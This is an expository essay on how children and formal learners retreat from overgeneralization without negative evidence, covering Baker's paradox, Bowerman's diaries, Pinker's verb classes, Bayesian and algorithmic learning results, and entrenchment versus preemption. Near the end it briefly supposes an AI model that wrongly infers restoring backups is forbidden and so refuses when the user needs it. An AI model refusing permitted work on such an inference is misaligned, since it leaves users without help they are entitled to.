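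To see whether recasts help children abandon errors, they tracked Adam, Eve and Sarah's use of articles, as in "the cat" and "a cat". In their data, the children used 9,335 singular nouns that needed an article and left it out 4,459 times. If recasts act as corrections, periods with many recasts should lead to fewer omissions in the following weeks. Instead, more recasts predicted less grammatical use of articles later. Data on a second construction, questions such as "What that can do?", suggested the same relationship.

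The result probably doesn't mean that recasts harm children. Parents may recast most where a child is having most trouble, and such trouble can last for months. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recasts do much to correct errors. Other studies had found that children use a construction more after adults recast it, and Morgan and colleagues reply that this is a different effect. A recast contains a positive example, so a child can learn to say "the cat" from it and still go on saying "cat" as well. Only saying "cat" is an overgeneralization, and the positive example isn't evidence against it.

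### Whether children need it

John Neil Bohannon and Laura Stanowicz argued in 1988 that if children's conversational partners supply corrective feedback, many of the innate constraints linguists had proposed become unnecessary. Marcus concluded instead that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning their errors.

His most useful observation here is that no kind of feedback reaches every child. If some children stop making a particular error without hearing it reformulated, reformulations can't be necessary for stopping, however much they help other children. This supports the assumption that children can overcome at least some errors without direct negative evidence. It doesn't show how they do so, and the clearest statement of that difficulty concerns a few ordinary English verbs.

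### Baker's paradox

A child hears both *give the books to the library* and *give the library the books*. She hears *tell the story to me* and *tell me the story*, and the same with *show* and *send*. She could reasonably conclude that a verb found in the first pattern can also appear in the second. Then she hears *donate the books to the library*. Her rule now produces *donate the library the books*, which most English speakers reject. Nothing she hears will contradict the rule, because it allows every normal sentence with "donate".

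Wang and colleagues give a similar example. English speakers can say *The water is boiling* and *Dad boiled some water*, but they can't turn *The baby laughed* into *Mom laughed the baby*. A child who has worked out that "boil", "break" and "roll" can all take an object has no obvious reason to exclude "laugh".

The linguist C. L. Baker described the problem in 1979. The pattern is productive, meaning speakers extend it to verbs they have never heard in it. Its exceptions look arbitrary, since a verb that can't be used in the pattern may mean almost the same as one that can. Nobody reliably tells learners which verbs are exceptions, yet adults agree on most of them.

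The paradox requires all three conditions. If the pattern were not productive, children could memorize the verbs that take it. If the exceptions followed a simple rule, children could learn the rule. If parents corrected every misuse, children could memorize the exceptions. Most early solutions deny one of these conditions.

The fact that people have never heard *donate the library the books* doesn't fully explain why they reject it. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, illustrate the problem with the passive. English speakers reject *One hour was lasted by the meeting* but accept *The editor was defenestrated by the writer*, even though "defenestrate" is so rare that most of them have probably never heard it in the passive either. A learner has to work out whether a form is missing because it is wrong or just by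 chance.

Children also cannot be born knowing all the exceptions, because some differ between languages. "Have" resists the passive in English, but Leong and Linzen point out that its counterpart in Kinyarwanda accepts it, in a sentence that translates word for word as "Two buttons are had by the shirt." English-speaking children therefore have to learn this exception.

The exceptions are less sharp than textbook examples suggest. Leong and Linzen had English speakers rate sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings for *Seventeen minutes was lasted by her speech* clustered near zero. With "took" in place of "lasted", ratings spread over the entire scale, and with "required", people split into those who liked the sentence and those who didn't. So a child doesn't always have an agreed boundary to find. This softens the paradox but doesn't remove it, because speakers do agree about "last"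 without having been taught to.

### The errors in Melissa Bowerman's diaries

Baker's answer was that children never form the general rule. He proposed that inborn limits on grammar lead them to learn separately which patterns each verb allows. A child who has only heard *donate the books to the library* would therefore never try *donate the library the books*, and so would have no error to unlearn.

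The linguist Melissa Bowerman had been keeping records that contradict this. She followed the speech of her two daughters closely from about the age of one, and continued to note certain kinds of error into their teens. Bowerman and Croft, in *The Acquisition of the English Causative Alternation*, list errors from these and similar records in three patterns:

| Pattern | What adult English allows | What a child said |
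|---|---|---|
| Causative: making something happen | *The chocolate melted* and *Mom melted the chocolate* | "he disappeared the green one" (age 7) |
| Dative: transferring something to someone | *I told the story to my parents* and *I told my parents the story* | "Don't say me that or you'll make me cry" (age 2) |
| Locative: putting something somewhere | *Harry loaded books onto the cart* and *Harry loaded the cart with books* | "Can I fill some salt into the bear?" (age 5, about a salt shaker) |

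Causative errors were the most frequent and persistent. The diaries contain 225 from one daughter, known as C, and 92 from the other, E. The errors began at around age two and largely disappeared at around 12. C was 12 when she said of some playdough, "Salt clings it together."

The girls often knew the adult form. At three, E complained that everybody made her cry. When her father said that he hadn't, she replied, "Yes, you did, you just cried me." C used "stay" to mean "keep" or "leave", as in *stay the door open*, at least 43 times over eight years, although she knew both verbs and usually used them. Even this error, one of the most persistent in the diaries, falls well short of Marcus's 85 repetitions, and C wasn't repeating the same sentence each time.

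A diary records what a parent happens to notice, so it can't show how often the girls got such verbs right. C's 225 errors average fewer than one every two weeks, and a defender of Baker could say that children are conservative nearly all the time. But a child who says "disappeared the green one" even occasionally has gone beyond the sentences she has heard, and something must explain why she later stops.

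Bowerman (1983), in *How do children avoid constructing an overly general grammar*, argued that children's errors weaken the case for innate constraints in general. Nativists had argued that without such constraints, children would end up with grammars that are too broad. But children do form overly broad grammars, in just the ways the constraints should have prevented, and still end up speaking normally. They must therefore have some way of narrowing their grammars, so a constraint can't be justified on the grounds that children couldn't correct an overly broad grammar without it.

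### Guessing the narrowest grammar first

A more flexible proposal is that children generalize but try narrower grammars first. Under the *subset principle*, which Robert Berwick developed in the 1980s from Angluin's work, a learner never adopts a grammar if a narrower one also fits everything she has heard. A positive example can then reveal any mistake she makes.

This works well when the child has to choose between a few fixed options. English words can begin with an *s* followed by another consonant, as in "store" and "smile", but Brazilian Portuguese words can't. If every child starts by assuming such words are impossible, English-speaking children soon hear one and change their minds, while Brazilian children never need to.

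The principle gives the wrong result for Baker's verbs. The narrowest grammar that fits what a child has heard is a list of verbs with the patterns she has heard each one in, such as "give" in both and "donate" in one. If she has only heard people *fax a message to John*, this grammar doesn't let her say *fax John a message*, which adults accept. She would avoid every error by never using a pattern with a verb she hadn't heard in it, just as the email assistant archives only the 20 emails it has already seen.

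The subset principle doesn't specify which rules are candidates, and its predictions depend entirely on that choice. The obvious repair is to exclude lists and allow only more general rules, but this leaves open which general rules to allow. The principle also provides no way to choose between two candidates that overlap when neither is a subset of the other. And if it governed how children learn these patterns, Bowerman's daughters should not have made their errors.

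### Pinker's verb classes

Steven Pinker tried to show that the exceptions aren't arbitrary. In 1984 he proposed that children start with a broad rule and gradually add conditions on which verbs it covers. The dative pattern, for instance, requires that someone will come to possess something. *Mary baked John a cake* is fine because John gets the cake, but *Jim washed Susan the dishes* is odd because washing the dishes doesn't give them to Susan.

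Two problems remained. First, "say" and "whisper" meet the condition as well as "tell" does, since all three pass on information, yet people don't say *whisper me the answer* as readily as *tell me the answer*. Second, if a child's broad rule already handles every sentence she hears, no positive example would prompt her to look for conditions to add to it.

Pinker's revised theory of 1989 therefore has children get the boundaries right from the start. Each pattern has a *broad-range rule* and one or more *narrow-range rules*. The broad-range rule for causatives relates two meanings:

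- *Y* acts or changes, as in *The ball rolled*.
- *X* acts on *Y* and thereby makes *Y* act or change, as in *John rolled the ball*.

A verb is a candidate only if it fits both meanings. This excludes "be" and "exist", which describe states rather than events. The narrow-range rules then pick out the classes of verbs that take the pattern. In English, one class contains verbs for changes of physical state with an outside cause, such as "melt" and "break". Another contains verbs for ways of moving, such as "roll" and "bounce". No such rule covers verbs of going in a particular direction ("rise", "fall"), appearing and vanishing, or expressing emotion.

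A child extends the pattern to other verbs in a class only if she has already heard at least one verb in that class take it. Hearing *The sun melted the ice* therefore allows her to say *boil the water*, because both verbs describe a physical change that something else brings about. She never hears anyone say *smile the baby* or *cry the baby*, so she does not extend the pattern to "laugh", which belongs to the same class. In effect, this is the subset principle applied to verb classes instead of individual verbs. For this to work, she must also group verbs into the right classes, and Pinker held that innate mechanisms tightly limit which classes she considers.

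"Donate" needs a separate explanation because it means nearly the same as "give". The usual suggestion is that short verbs of native English origin tend to allow the dative pattern, while longer verbs from Latin, such as "donate" and "contribute", tend not to. A child can't know where a verb came from but might notice how it sounds. The tendency has exceptions, such as "assign", which comes from Latin but is acceptable in *The teacher assigned me a seat*.

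Jess Gropen, Pinker and colleagues tested part of the theory in 1991 with made-up verbs. They showed children and adults someone moving items to a surface or container, and named the action neutrally, as in "this is mooping". When the items moved in a distinctive manner, people tended to make them the direct object of the new verb, as in *pour the water*. When the surface or container changed its shape, color or fullness, they were more likely to make that the direct object, as in *fill the glass*. So people can infer an unfamiliar verb's grammar from its meaning, without having heard the verb used that way.

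That supports the link between meaning and grammar that Pinker relies on. The claim that children never generalize beyond the right narrow class needs separate evidence, and the early experiments that Bowerman and Croft review found none. In a later experiment, Patricia Brooks and Michael Tomasello taught children one new verb for spinning and another for going up a ramp. Children older than four and a half were more willing to use the spinning verb causatively, as the theory predicts. Children aged two and a half treated the verbs alike, though on Pinker's account they should already have known the difference. The older children may instead have been responding to how direct the action was, because the experimenter pushed the object itself to make it spin but pulled a rope to move it up the ramp.

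Pinker had two explanations for errors like those in the diaries. A child may have the wrong meaning for a verb. If she thinks "fill" means something like "pour", then *fill some salt into the bear* is correct given that meaning, and she will stop making the error once she has seen enough things become full without any pouring. Or she may stretch the broad-range rule in the moment because she lacks a better word, as adults sometimes do. Her grammar would then contain nothing she had to unlearn.

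In *The retreat from transitive-causative overgeneralization errors*, Ambridge and Ambridge give some support to the idea that such errors serve a purpose. They draw on a diary that Ben Ambridge kept of his daughter Chloe's speech up to the age of four, and argue that many of her errors suited the situation better than the adult form would have.

But neither explanation fits Bowerman's daughters well. They used "go", "come" and "disappear" like adults when the verbs had no object, so it is hard to say what they had misunderstood about the verbs' meanings. A missing word can't explain C's use of "stay" either, since she already had "keep" and "leave". The girls also broke the broad-range rule, which is supposed to limit even spontaneous inventions. C said "I meant to be it like this" about a styrofoam Christmas tree, although "be" doesn't describe an event. E said "This is aching my legs"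 while climbing the stairs.

Pinker had noticed that few of the recorded errors involved making another person do something, as in "you just cried me". Most errors with verbs like "walk" or "eat" were about dolls, which can't act for themselves. He took this as a sign that the girls followed the broad-range rule's requirement that *X* act on *Y* directly. Bowerman and Croft checked whether the girls had fewer occasions for such errors. They counted how often each girl talked about causing an action, including in correct sentences such as *she made me sing*. When C talked about making a person do or feel something, she used the erroneous form in 14 of 20 cases. With verbs of direction such as "fall", she did so in 45 of 61. E's figures were 6 of 11 and 26 of 34. The differences were not statistically significant, though with numbers this small only a large difference would have been. These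 error rates are probably too high, because a parent keeping a diary is more likely to write down a mistake than a correct sentence.

The diaries count against a gradual version of the theory, in which children start by generalizing too broadly and discover the verb classes over time. Under that version, errors with verbs furthest in meaning from "melt" and "roll" should disappear first. But errors with verbs of deliberate action, thought and emotion lasted as long as errors with verbs much closer to the core classes, and all of them faded out together at about age 12.

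This evidence comes from only two sisters, and other evidence gives meaning a larger role. *A Semantics-Based Approach to the "no negative evidence" problem* cites earlier studies as evidence that children do use the difference between actions with an inner cause, such as giggling, and those that someone else can bring about. That could explain why children come to reject *Don't giggle me*. It doesn't explain how they learn to reject similar uses of "overflow", which describes a physical change with an outside cause, like "melt" and "break". At six, C warned her mother, "You're gonna overflow the spoon with medicine." She could not have learned from the verb's meaning that this was wrong. For such cases Bowerman and Croft turned to entrenchment, the idea that a child hears a verb so often in its usual patterns that she stops using it in others.

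## When absence counts as evidence, from 1969

The teacher in Gold's proof can repeat old examples for as long as it takes to mislead the learner, which a teacher who picks examples at random can't do. Suppose each email a user archives is an independent random pick from the emails she wants archived, and that receipts would make up a tenth of those emails if she wanted them archived. If she does want them archived, the chance that 20 picks include no receipt is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For 100 picks it is about 1 in 38,000, so by then the absence of receipts is strong evidence that she doesn't want them archived.

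To reach this conclusion, an email assistant must know roughly how often receipts would turn up if she allowed them. Results about learning from random examples differ mainly in how much they assume the learner knows about such frequencies.

### Grammars with probabilities

Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, assumed that the learner knows a great deal. The learner starts with a list of probabilistic context-free grammars and a prior probability for each, meaning its probability before any examples arrive. These grammars attach a probability to each choice of rule, so each grammar determines how often every sentence should occur as well as which sentences are possible. One grammar on the list produces the example sentences, each independently of the others. Horning called this last assumption "the really strong condition".

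His learner multiplies each grammar's prior by the probability that the grammar would produce the sentences so far, and guesses the grammar with the highest product. The list of grammars is infinite, but the learner only has to compare finitely many of them, which makes the procedure computable. It finds the first grammar that can produce every sentence so far and calculates its product. A grammar's product can't exceed its prior, so the learner can ignore every grammar whose prior is below the first grammar's product.

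Horning proved that with enough sentences, the probability of a wrong guess falls below any level we choose. Misleading samples are still possible, but their probability approaches zero. A poor choice of priors delays learning but doesn't prevent it, as long as the right grammar starts with some positive probability.

In one of Horning's examples, the learner sees ten strings: b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaa, aabb and bbaba. One candidate grammar produces every string of *a*'s and *b*'s. Another produces only strings with an even number of *a*'s, a pattern that all ten strings fit. The broad grammar is shorter, and Horning's priors make it 256 times as probable at the start. But it has four equally likely options at each letter, while the narrow grammar has three. The sample contains 32 letters, so its probability is (1/4)³² under the broad grammar and (1/3)³², about 10,000 times as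 high, under the narrow one. The narrow grammar ends up ahead by about 39 to 1 (Horning rounded his logarithms and got 44), even though nobody told the learner that a string with three *a*'s was wrong.

The method is computable but impractical. Even in this small example, Horning's learner has to consider hundreds or thousands of grammars, of which only about 20 fit the ten strings. For grammars two or three times as complex, he expected the number to reach millions or billions.

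Clark's *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* proves a stronger version, in which the learner settles on the right language with probability one. The proof uses missing strings directly as evidence. If *p* is the probability of the rarest of a candidate language's first *n* strings, the chance that at least one of those strings is still missing after *m* examples is at most *n*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. With ten strings and a *p* of 1%, that chance is about 1 in 2,300 after 1,000 examples. If one is still missing by then, the candidate is probably wrong.

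### Why randomness is not enough

In 1988 Angluin showed that random examples solve Gold's problem only if the learner also knows something about their probabilities.

No learner in Gold's game could succeed on the class made up of the sets *S*ₙ = {1, ..., *n*} and the set **N** of all positive integers. Suppose the learner now knows that if the target is **N**, each number *k* comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ. Numbers above 5 should then appear about once in 32 draws, and 200 draws without one would happen only about once in 570 attempts. If the learner has seen nothing above 5 after 200 draws, it has good reason to prefer *S*₅ to **N**.

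Now suppose the learner doesn't know the probabilities. The target could be **N**, with numbers above 5 coming up once in a million draws. Then 200 draws will almost always look as if they came from *S*₅. A hostile teacher can no longer order the examples, but she can still mislead the learner by choosing their probabilities.

Angluin's result covers every class that no learner can identify from positive examples in Gold's game. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (*On the Limits of Language Generation*, 2024) explain that for any such class and any learner, some target and some choice of probabilities give the learner at least a one-in-three chance of never settling on a correct answer. They strengthen this to a one-in-three chance of making infinitely many wrong guesses. Restricting the teacher to probabilities that a program can compute doesn't help the learner, but adding negative examples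 does. If the random examples come from all possible strings, each correctly labelled, a learner can identify any class whose languages it can list, and its chance of error falls exponentially.

Angluin also found a condition under which positive examples are enough. According to Vitányi and Chater's *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013), the candidates must be a list of probability distributions, and a single program must be able to calculate any probability in any of them to any required accuracy. A computable learner can then identify the right distribution by comparing the candidates with the observed frequencies. No such list can include every computable distribution, so the learner must start with a restricted set of candidates.

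Kapur and Bilardi's *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (1992) showed that a learner needs only a lower bound on how often each string in a candidate language would occur. If a sentence would make up at least 1% of what a child hears, 500 sentences without it are good evidence that it isn't in the language. For a passive such as *was defenestrated*, the lower bound would be so small that a child might learn nothing from its absence, even over a lifetime.

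Random examples still guarantee something without any such knowledge, but the guarantee does little to prevent overgeneralization. In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) study a learner that aims only for its guess to contain as many future examples as possible. If the set of all strings is a candidate, guessing it always earns a perfect score, because the strings it wrongly includes never occur as examples and are "statistically invisible".

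### A learner that prefers short descriptions

Horning had to assume a list of grammars, and sentences that were independent of each other. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, assume only that what the learner hears is the output of some computer program that takes coin flips as input. The program can make sentences depend on each other in any computable way. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, point out that what the learner hears could even switch between languages partway through.

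The learner considers every program that could have produced the input and weights each one by its length, halving the weight for every extra bit. It uses the weighted mixture to predict what comes next. In effect, it looks for the shortest description of the grammar and the sentences together.

Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with contractions. English speakers say *He's taller than she is*, but not *He is taller than she's*. A grammar that allows contraction everywhere is simpler, but it makes what people say less predictable. Suppose that stating the exception takes 50 extra bits, and that the simpler grammar gives a contraction a 50% chance at the end of a sentence. Each time someone ends a sentence with "she is", the simpler grammar needs one bit to record that they didn't contract it. The grammar with the exception doesn't need that bit, so it gives the shorter overall description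 after more than 50 such sentences. If the simpler grammar gives contractions only a 10% chance, it takes about 330 sentences for the exception to give the shorter description, because each missing contraction is less surprising.

Chater and Vitányi prove that such a learner can overgeneralize only to a limited extent. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces sentences with the true probabilities. The learner's mixture includes that program, so the learner always gives the actual input at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. On average, its predictions therefore waste at most *K* bits in total, however much it hears. Each time it gives a tenth of its probability to words that can't come next, it wastes at least log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. If *K* is 1,000, it could do this at most about 6,600 times on average.

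They conclude that if the learner guessed every next word, its expected number of ungrammatical guesses would be at most *K*/ln 2, even over an endless input. The average number of such errors per word therefore falls to zero. Their proof supports a smaller bound, *K* ln 2.

But no program can be this learner, because the exact weights are uncomputable, although programs can approximate them. Without a value for *K*, we also can't use the theorem to work out how long learning takes. *K* could be very large because it covers everything that affects what people say, including what they know and what they want to talk about. Chater and Vitányi say they haven't shown that children can learn this way.

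*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that the result depends on restricting the data the learner must handle, and that even this restriction doesn't make it feasible to learn every computable language. The objection is right about feasibility, but it doesn't support the claim Chater and Vitányi set out to refute, that positive examples can never reveal an overgeneralization.

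The learner in Vitányi and Chater's 2013 paper is computable again, but it again has to choose from a restricted list of candidates. An earlier version of the paper had claimed more, and other researchers responded by proving that no program can identify every computable source of dependent data. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) develops the 2007 idea into a learning model that also starts from the space of all computations.

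### The size principle

Both Horning's learner and the ideal learner can favor a narrow rule because such a rule spreads its probability over fewer possibilities. The simplest version of this idea is the *size principle*, which the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum made central to his work on how people learn concepts.

Suppose the true set is *h*, with |*h*| members, and each example is a random member of it. Any particular member then has probability 1/|*h*| of being the next example. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

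P(*n* examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ if all the examples belong to *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Take a narrow rule that allows 10 actions and a broad rule that allows the same 10 and 90 more. Each example from the 10 has probability 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by 10. Suppose the learner starts out thinking the broad rule 100 times as likely:

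| Examples seen, all among the 10 | Odds if they come from the permitted actions | Odds if someone picks actions regardless of permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 for the broad rule | 100 to 1 for the broad rule |
| 1 | 10 to 1 for the broad rule | 100 to 1 for the broad rule |
| 2 | Even | 100 to 1 for the broad rule |
| 3 | 10 to 1 for the narrow rule | 100 to 1 for the broad rule |

If the fourth example is one of the other 90 actions, the narrow rule's probability drops to zero. The learner therefore gives up a narrow rule as soon as it sees an exception, but gives up a broad rule gradually, as examples that fit the narrow rule accumulate.

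The formula requires a finite set, because nobody can pick from an infinite set with equal chances. For infinite languages, the learner needs unequal probabilities like those in Horning's grammars. In *Learning from Positive Data*, Muggleton uses a Bayesian approach to show that a learner can acquire grammars and logic programs from positive examples with arbitrarily low expected error. This is a weaker goal than identifying the target exactly.

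### How the examples were chosen

The middle column of the table assumes *strong sampling*, in which the examples come from the target set. The last column assumes *weak sampling*, in which someone picks items without regard to the target and then labels them.

Suppose a manager picks actions at random from everything the software can do and tells the assistant whether each is allowed. The chance that she picks a particular action doesn't depend on the rule. If she picks one of the 10 actions that both rules allow, she will label it "allowed" in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, whether the assistant sees three such examples or 3,000. The assistant can tell which rule is correct only if she picks one of the other 90 actions, and one such label is enough.

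It also matters whether the assistant sees the rejected items. If the manager lists actions at random, crosses out the forbidden ones and shows the assistant only the rest, the assistant sees a random sample of the permitted actions. The size principle then applies again, even though the manager first picked actions without regard to permission.

In 2007, Fei Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people take this into account. They taught adults and preschool children made-up words for unfamiliar objects. In one condition, an experimenter who knew the word chose three examples, all of the same narrow kind. In the other, the experimenter labeled one object and the participant chose two more, usually close matches to the first, which the experimenter then confirmed. Both groups ended up with three very similar examples, but participants were more likely to restrict the word to the narrow kind if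 the experimenter had chosen all three.

The size principle predicts this result. If the word had a broad meaning, an experimenter picking examples of it would probably have included something different. But a child who picks near-copies of the first object would hear "yes" whether the meaning was narrow or broad. The experimenter may also have seemed to be choosing helpful examples, which would make the narrow reading even more likely.

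Infants seem to make a similar distinction. In 2010 Hyowon Gweon, Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz showed 15-month-olds an experimenter taking three blue balls out of a box and making them squeak. The infants were more likely to try to make a yellow ball squeak when the box held mostly blue balls than when it held mostly yellow ones. An experimenter picking at random would be unlikely to take three blue balls from a mostly yellow box, so she may have chosen them because only the blue ones squeak.

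### Learning how far to generalize

For Baker's verbs, a child needs to know how much a missing use should count. If she has heard a new verb once, in one pattern, she must judge whether to expect it in the other. Amy Perfors, Tenenbaum and Elizabeth Wonnacott proposed in 2010 that she can work this out from the other verbs she knows.

Their model is *hierarchical*, meaning that it learns at several levels at once. At the lower level, it estimates how often each verb appears in each pattern. At the higher level, it estimates the average across verbs and how closely individual verbs follow that average. If a verb has occurred *n* times, *k* of them in a given pattern, the model expects the pattern to make up this share of the verb's future uses:

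(*k* + *αβ*) / (*n* + *α*)

Here *β* is the pattern's average share across verbs, and *α* measures how closely verbs follow the average. The model infers both from the data.

Suppose two patterns are equally common overall, so that *β* is 0.5, and the child hears a new verb once, in the first pattern. If most verbs she knows appear in both patterns, *α* might be 10, and she should expect the new verb in the second pattern 45% of the time. If nearly every verb appears in only one pattern, *α* might be 0.1, and she should expect the second pattern less than 5% of the time. With *α* at 10, she should still expect the second pattern about 17% of the time after hearing the verb 20 times in the first. A missing use is therefore stronger evidence when most other verbs appear in only one pattern.

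Adults behave in much the same way. Wonnacott, Elissa Newport and Michael Tanenhaus had taught people small artificial languages. In one language, every verb appeared in the same two patterns, and in another, each verb appeared in only one of them. The learners then heard new verbs in a single pattern. Those who had learned the first language readily used the new verbs in the other pattern too, while those who had learned the second mostly didn't. The model reproduced this difference.

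Perfors and colleagues also gave the model dative verbs taken from adults' speech to a child. Like children, it overgeneralized at first and did so less as it received more data, especially with frequent verbs. This resembles entrenchment, except that the model also learns how much weight to give to a verb's frequency. It can therefore resolve Baker's paradox without corrections or an innate list of verb classes. But it treats each use of a verb as a random draw from the patterns the verb allows, so it cannot distinguish a pattern that the grammar excludes from one that speakers avoid for some other reason.

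### Missing for another reason

All these methods infer that something is prohibited because it is absent from the examples. This inference is only as reliable as the learner's assumption about how the examples were produced, and a learner with the wrong assumption can become extremely confident in a false conclusion.

Suppose that, of the earlier rules allowing 10 and 100 actions, the broad one is true, but out of habit the user picks one of the narrow rule's 10 actions about 90% of the time. The chance that ten examples in a row all come from those 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. When that happens, a learner that assumes she picks evenly from everything permitted will favor the narrow rule by 100 million to 1. A learner that accounted for her habit would still favor the broad rule by about 35 to 1.

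Examples can also depend on each other. If she selects three old newsletters with one click, the assistant has seen only one choice. Counting it once would leave the odds in the table at 10 to 1 for the broad rule, whereas counting it three times would make them 10 to 1 for the narrow rule. Vitányi and Chater describe an extreme case in which a source that always produces *a* looks the same as one that will switch to *b* after a fixed number of *a*'s, until the switch happens. A user who works through one folder before opening the next is like the second source.

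Some permitted items may never appear. Chater and Vitányi mention sentences with 1,000 clauses joined by "and", which English grammar allows but nobody says. A learner that only has to predict speech can treat such sentences as impossible without predicting any worse. For an agent, the same mistake can cause problems. A user who never restores a backup while her assistant is watching may just not have lost any files yet. If the assistant concludes that restoring backups is forbidden, it will refuse to do so when she needs it.

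## How children retreat from overgeneralization, experiments since 1999

Suppose a child has heard *The baby laughed* 90 times and *Daddy made the baby laugh* ten times, but has never heard *Daddy laughed the baby*. If children learn by *entrenchment*, all 100 sentences count against *laughed the baby*, because they all use "laugh" in other patterns. If children learn by *preemption*, only the ten sentences with "made" count, because only those speakers meant that someone caused the laughter and could have said *laughed the baby* instead.

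According to the entrenchment account, learners use frequency to tell an excluded form from one that is missing by chance. *Learning What NOT to Say* (Boyd and Goldberg, 2011) reports the linguist Anatol Stefanowitsch's calculation of how often "say" should occur in the pattern of *Dad told Sue something nice*. In a corpus containing 136,551 verbs, the pattern occurs 1,824 times and "say" occurs 3,333 times. If the two were independent, "say" would occur in the pattern about 45 times (1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551). It never does, so a learner who kept such counts could conclude that *Dad said Sue something nice* is wrong.

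Boyd and Goldberg object that these counts rule out too much. "Cough" and "snore" are common verbs that almost never take an object, yet people accept *The python coughed her back out* and *He's snoring his head off*. The counts also rule out too little, because nobody expects to hear a rare verb in a rare pattern, so its absence is uninformative. Preemption avoids the first problem. Hearing *He snored* often is no reason to avoid *He snored his head off*, because the two sentences differ in meaning.

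Preemption is easiest to see with single words, where hearing "went" teaches children not to say "goed". It is harder to see with whole sentences, because two patterns rarely have exactly the same use. *She told the story to me* and *She told me the story* differ slightly in emphasis, so a child who expected one and heard the other may only have misjudged the emphasis. Boyd and Goldberg therefore call the process statistical. A single mismatch is weak evidence, but a child who repeatedly expects *explained me the story* and hears *explained the story to me* should eventually give up the first. They treat parents' recasts of children's errors as a special case of this process.

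### Ratings of real verbs

Preemption and entrenchment are hard to test separately because every sentence that counts under preemption also counts under entrenchment. Verbs that are common overall also tend to be common in the competing pattern. In one large corpus, Boyd and Goldberg found *make something disappear* ten times as often as *make something vanish*. Both accounts therefore predict that people will dislike *She disappeared it* more than *She vanished it*. This is a case of *collinearity*, in which two predictors rise and fall together and a regression can't separate their effects.

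For a few verbs, entrenchment and preemption make different predictions. In transcripts of children talking with their caregivers, Wang and colleagues counted 1,781 uses of "laugh", 99 of them in sentences like *She made him laugh*. "Cry" occurred 6,166 times, but only 49 times in such sentences. Entrenchment therefore predicts that *cried the baby* sounds worse than *laughed the baby*, and preemption predicts the reverse. One pair of verbs can't show which account is right, though, since laughing and crying differ in other ways too.

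Ambridge, Pine and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of verb semantic class and verb frequency (entrenchment)*, asked children aged five to six and nine to ten, and adults, to rate sentences on a five-point scale. They used three pairs of common and rarer verbs ("fall" and "tumble", "disappear" and "vanish", "laugh" and "giggle"), and a made-up verb for each pair. At every age, people preferred the correct sentence to the overgeneralized one most strongly for common verbs, less for rarer verbs and least for made-up ones. They count this as support for entrenchment, but preemption predicts the same order.

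Among the made-up verbs, the preference for correct sentences was strongest with those for expressing emotion, and it grew between the ages of five and ten. Nobody had heard these verbs outside the experiment, so differences in everyday frequency can't explain why people were stricter about some than others. Something like Pinker's classes of verbs with similar meanings seems to play a part.

Later studies tried to separate the effects of the two kinds of frequency statistically, with conflicting results. *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015) reported ratings from 72 people at each of three ages. From the age of nine, people rated an error as worse the more often its verb occurred overall. How often the verb occurred in the nearest synonymous pattern made no detectable difference. This favored entrenchment, but the result depended on a regression to separate the effects of two overlapping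 counts.

Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, re-examined five earlier papers whose results seemed to contradict each other. They reanalyzed four sets of data, ran a larger version of one experiment and combined the results in a meta-analysis. They found effects of both kinds of frequency. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, summarize these effects as reliable but rarely separable. The meta-analysis makes it hard to maintain that frequency is irrelevant, but it doesn't show which sentences children count.

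*The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* reports ratings from children and adults who spoke English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew or K'iche', a Mayan language. Frequency mattered at all ages in every language except K'iche', for which the researchers had too little recorded speech to count verbs well. Even with more languages, the measures of frequency were again too closely correlated for the researchers to tell which kind mattered.

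Robenalt and Goldberg (2015) avoided some of the overlap by comparing errors that have an established alternative with unusual sentences that don't. *Disappear a rabbit* has a ready alternative, *make a rabbit disappear*, and people rated it lower than *vanish a rabbit*, which uses a rarer verb. English has no equally standard way to say that a lifeguard *swam the children to shore*, and here people rated the common verb *swim* no lower than the rare verb *backstroke*. If a verb's frequency alone made people reject new uses, they should have rated *swim* lower too.

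### Controlling what people hear

Researchers can invent a verb and control every sentence in which a child hears it, which they can't do with a familiar verb like "laugh". Brooks and Tomasello (1999) did this in *How children constrain their argument structure constructions* with 96 children, 32 each at ages two and a half, four and a half, and six to seven. They taught each child two made-up verbs, one with an object and one without. Half the children also heard a competing form of each verb. For example, some heard both *The cow is chamming* and *Ernie's making the cow cham*. An experimenter then asked, "What did Ernie do to the cow?"

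Six- and seven-year-olds who had heard the competing form were less than half as likely to answer *Ernie chammed the cow* as those who had not. Preemption also had an effect at four and a half, but not at two and a half. However, the competing form gave children a ready-made answer to the question, so they may have used it because it came to mind first, without having concluded that *chammed the cow* was wrong.

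Boyd and Goldberg's experiments tested adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid". English speakers say *the sleepy boy* but avoid *the asleep boy*, preferring *the boy who's asleep*. Neither meaning nor sound alone explains this, since *the scared child* and *the astute comment* are both fine. In each experiment, about 20 adults saw pairs of labeled animals on a screen, such as one cow labeled "asleep" and another labeled "vigilant". When one animal moved to a star, the participant had to say which one, and could say either *the asleep cow* or *the cow that's asleep*. Some labels were made-up adjectives, including four of the "asleep" type, such as "ablim" and "adax".

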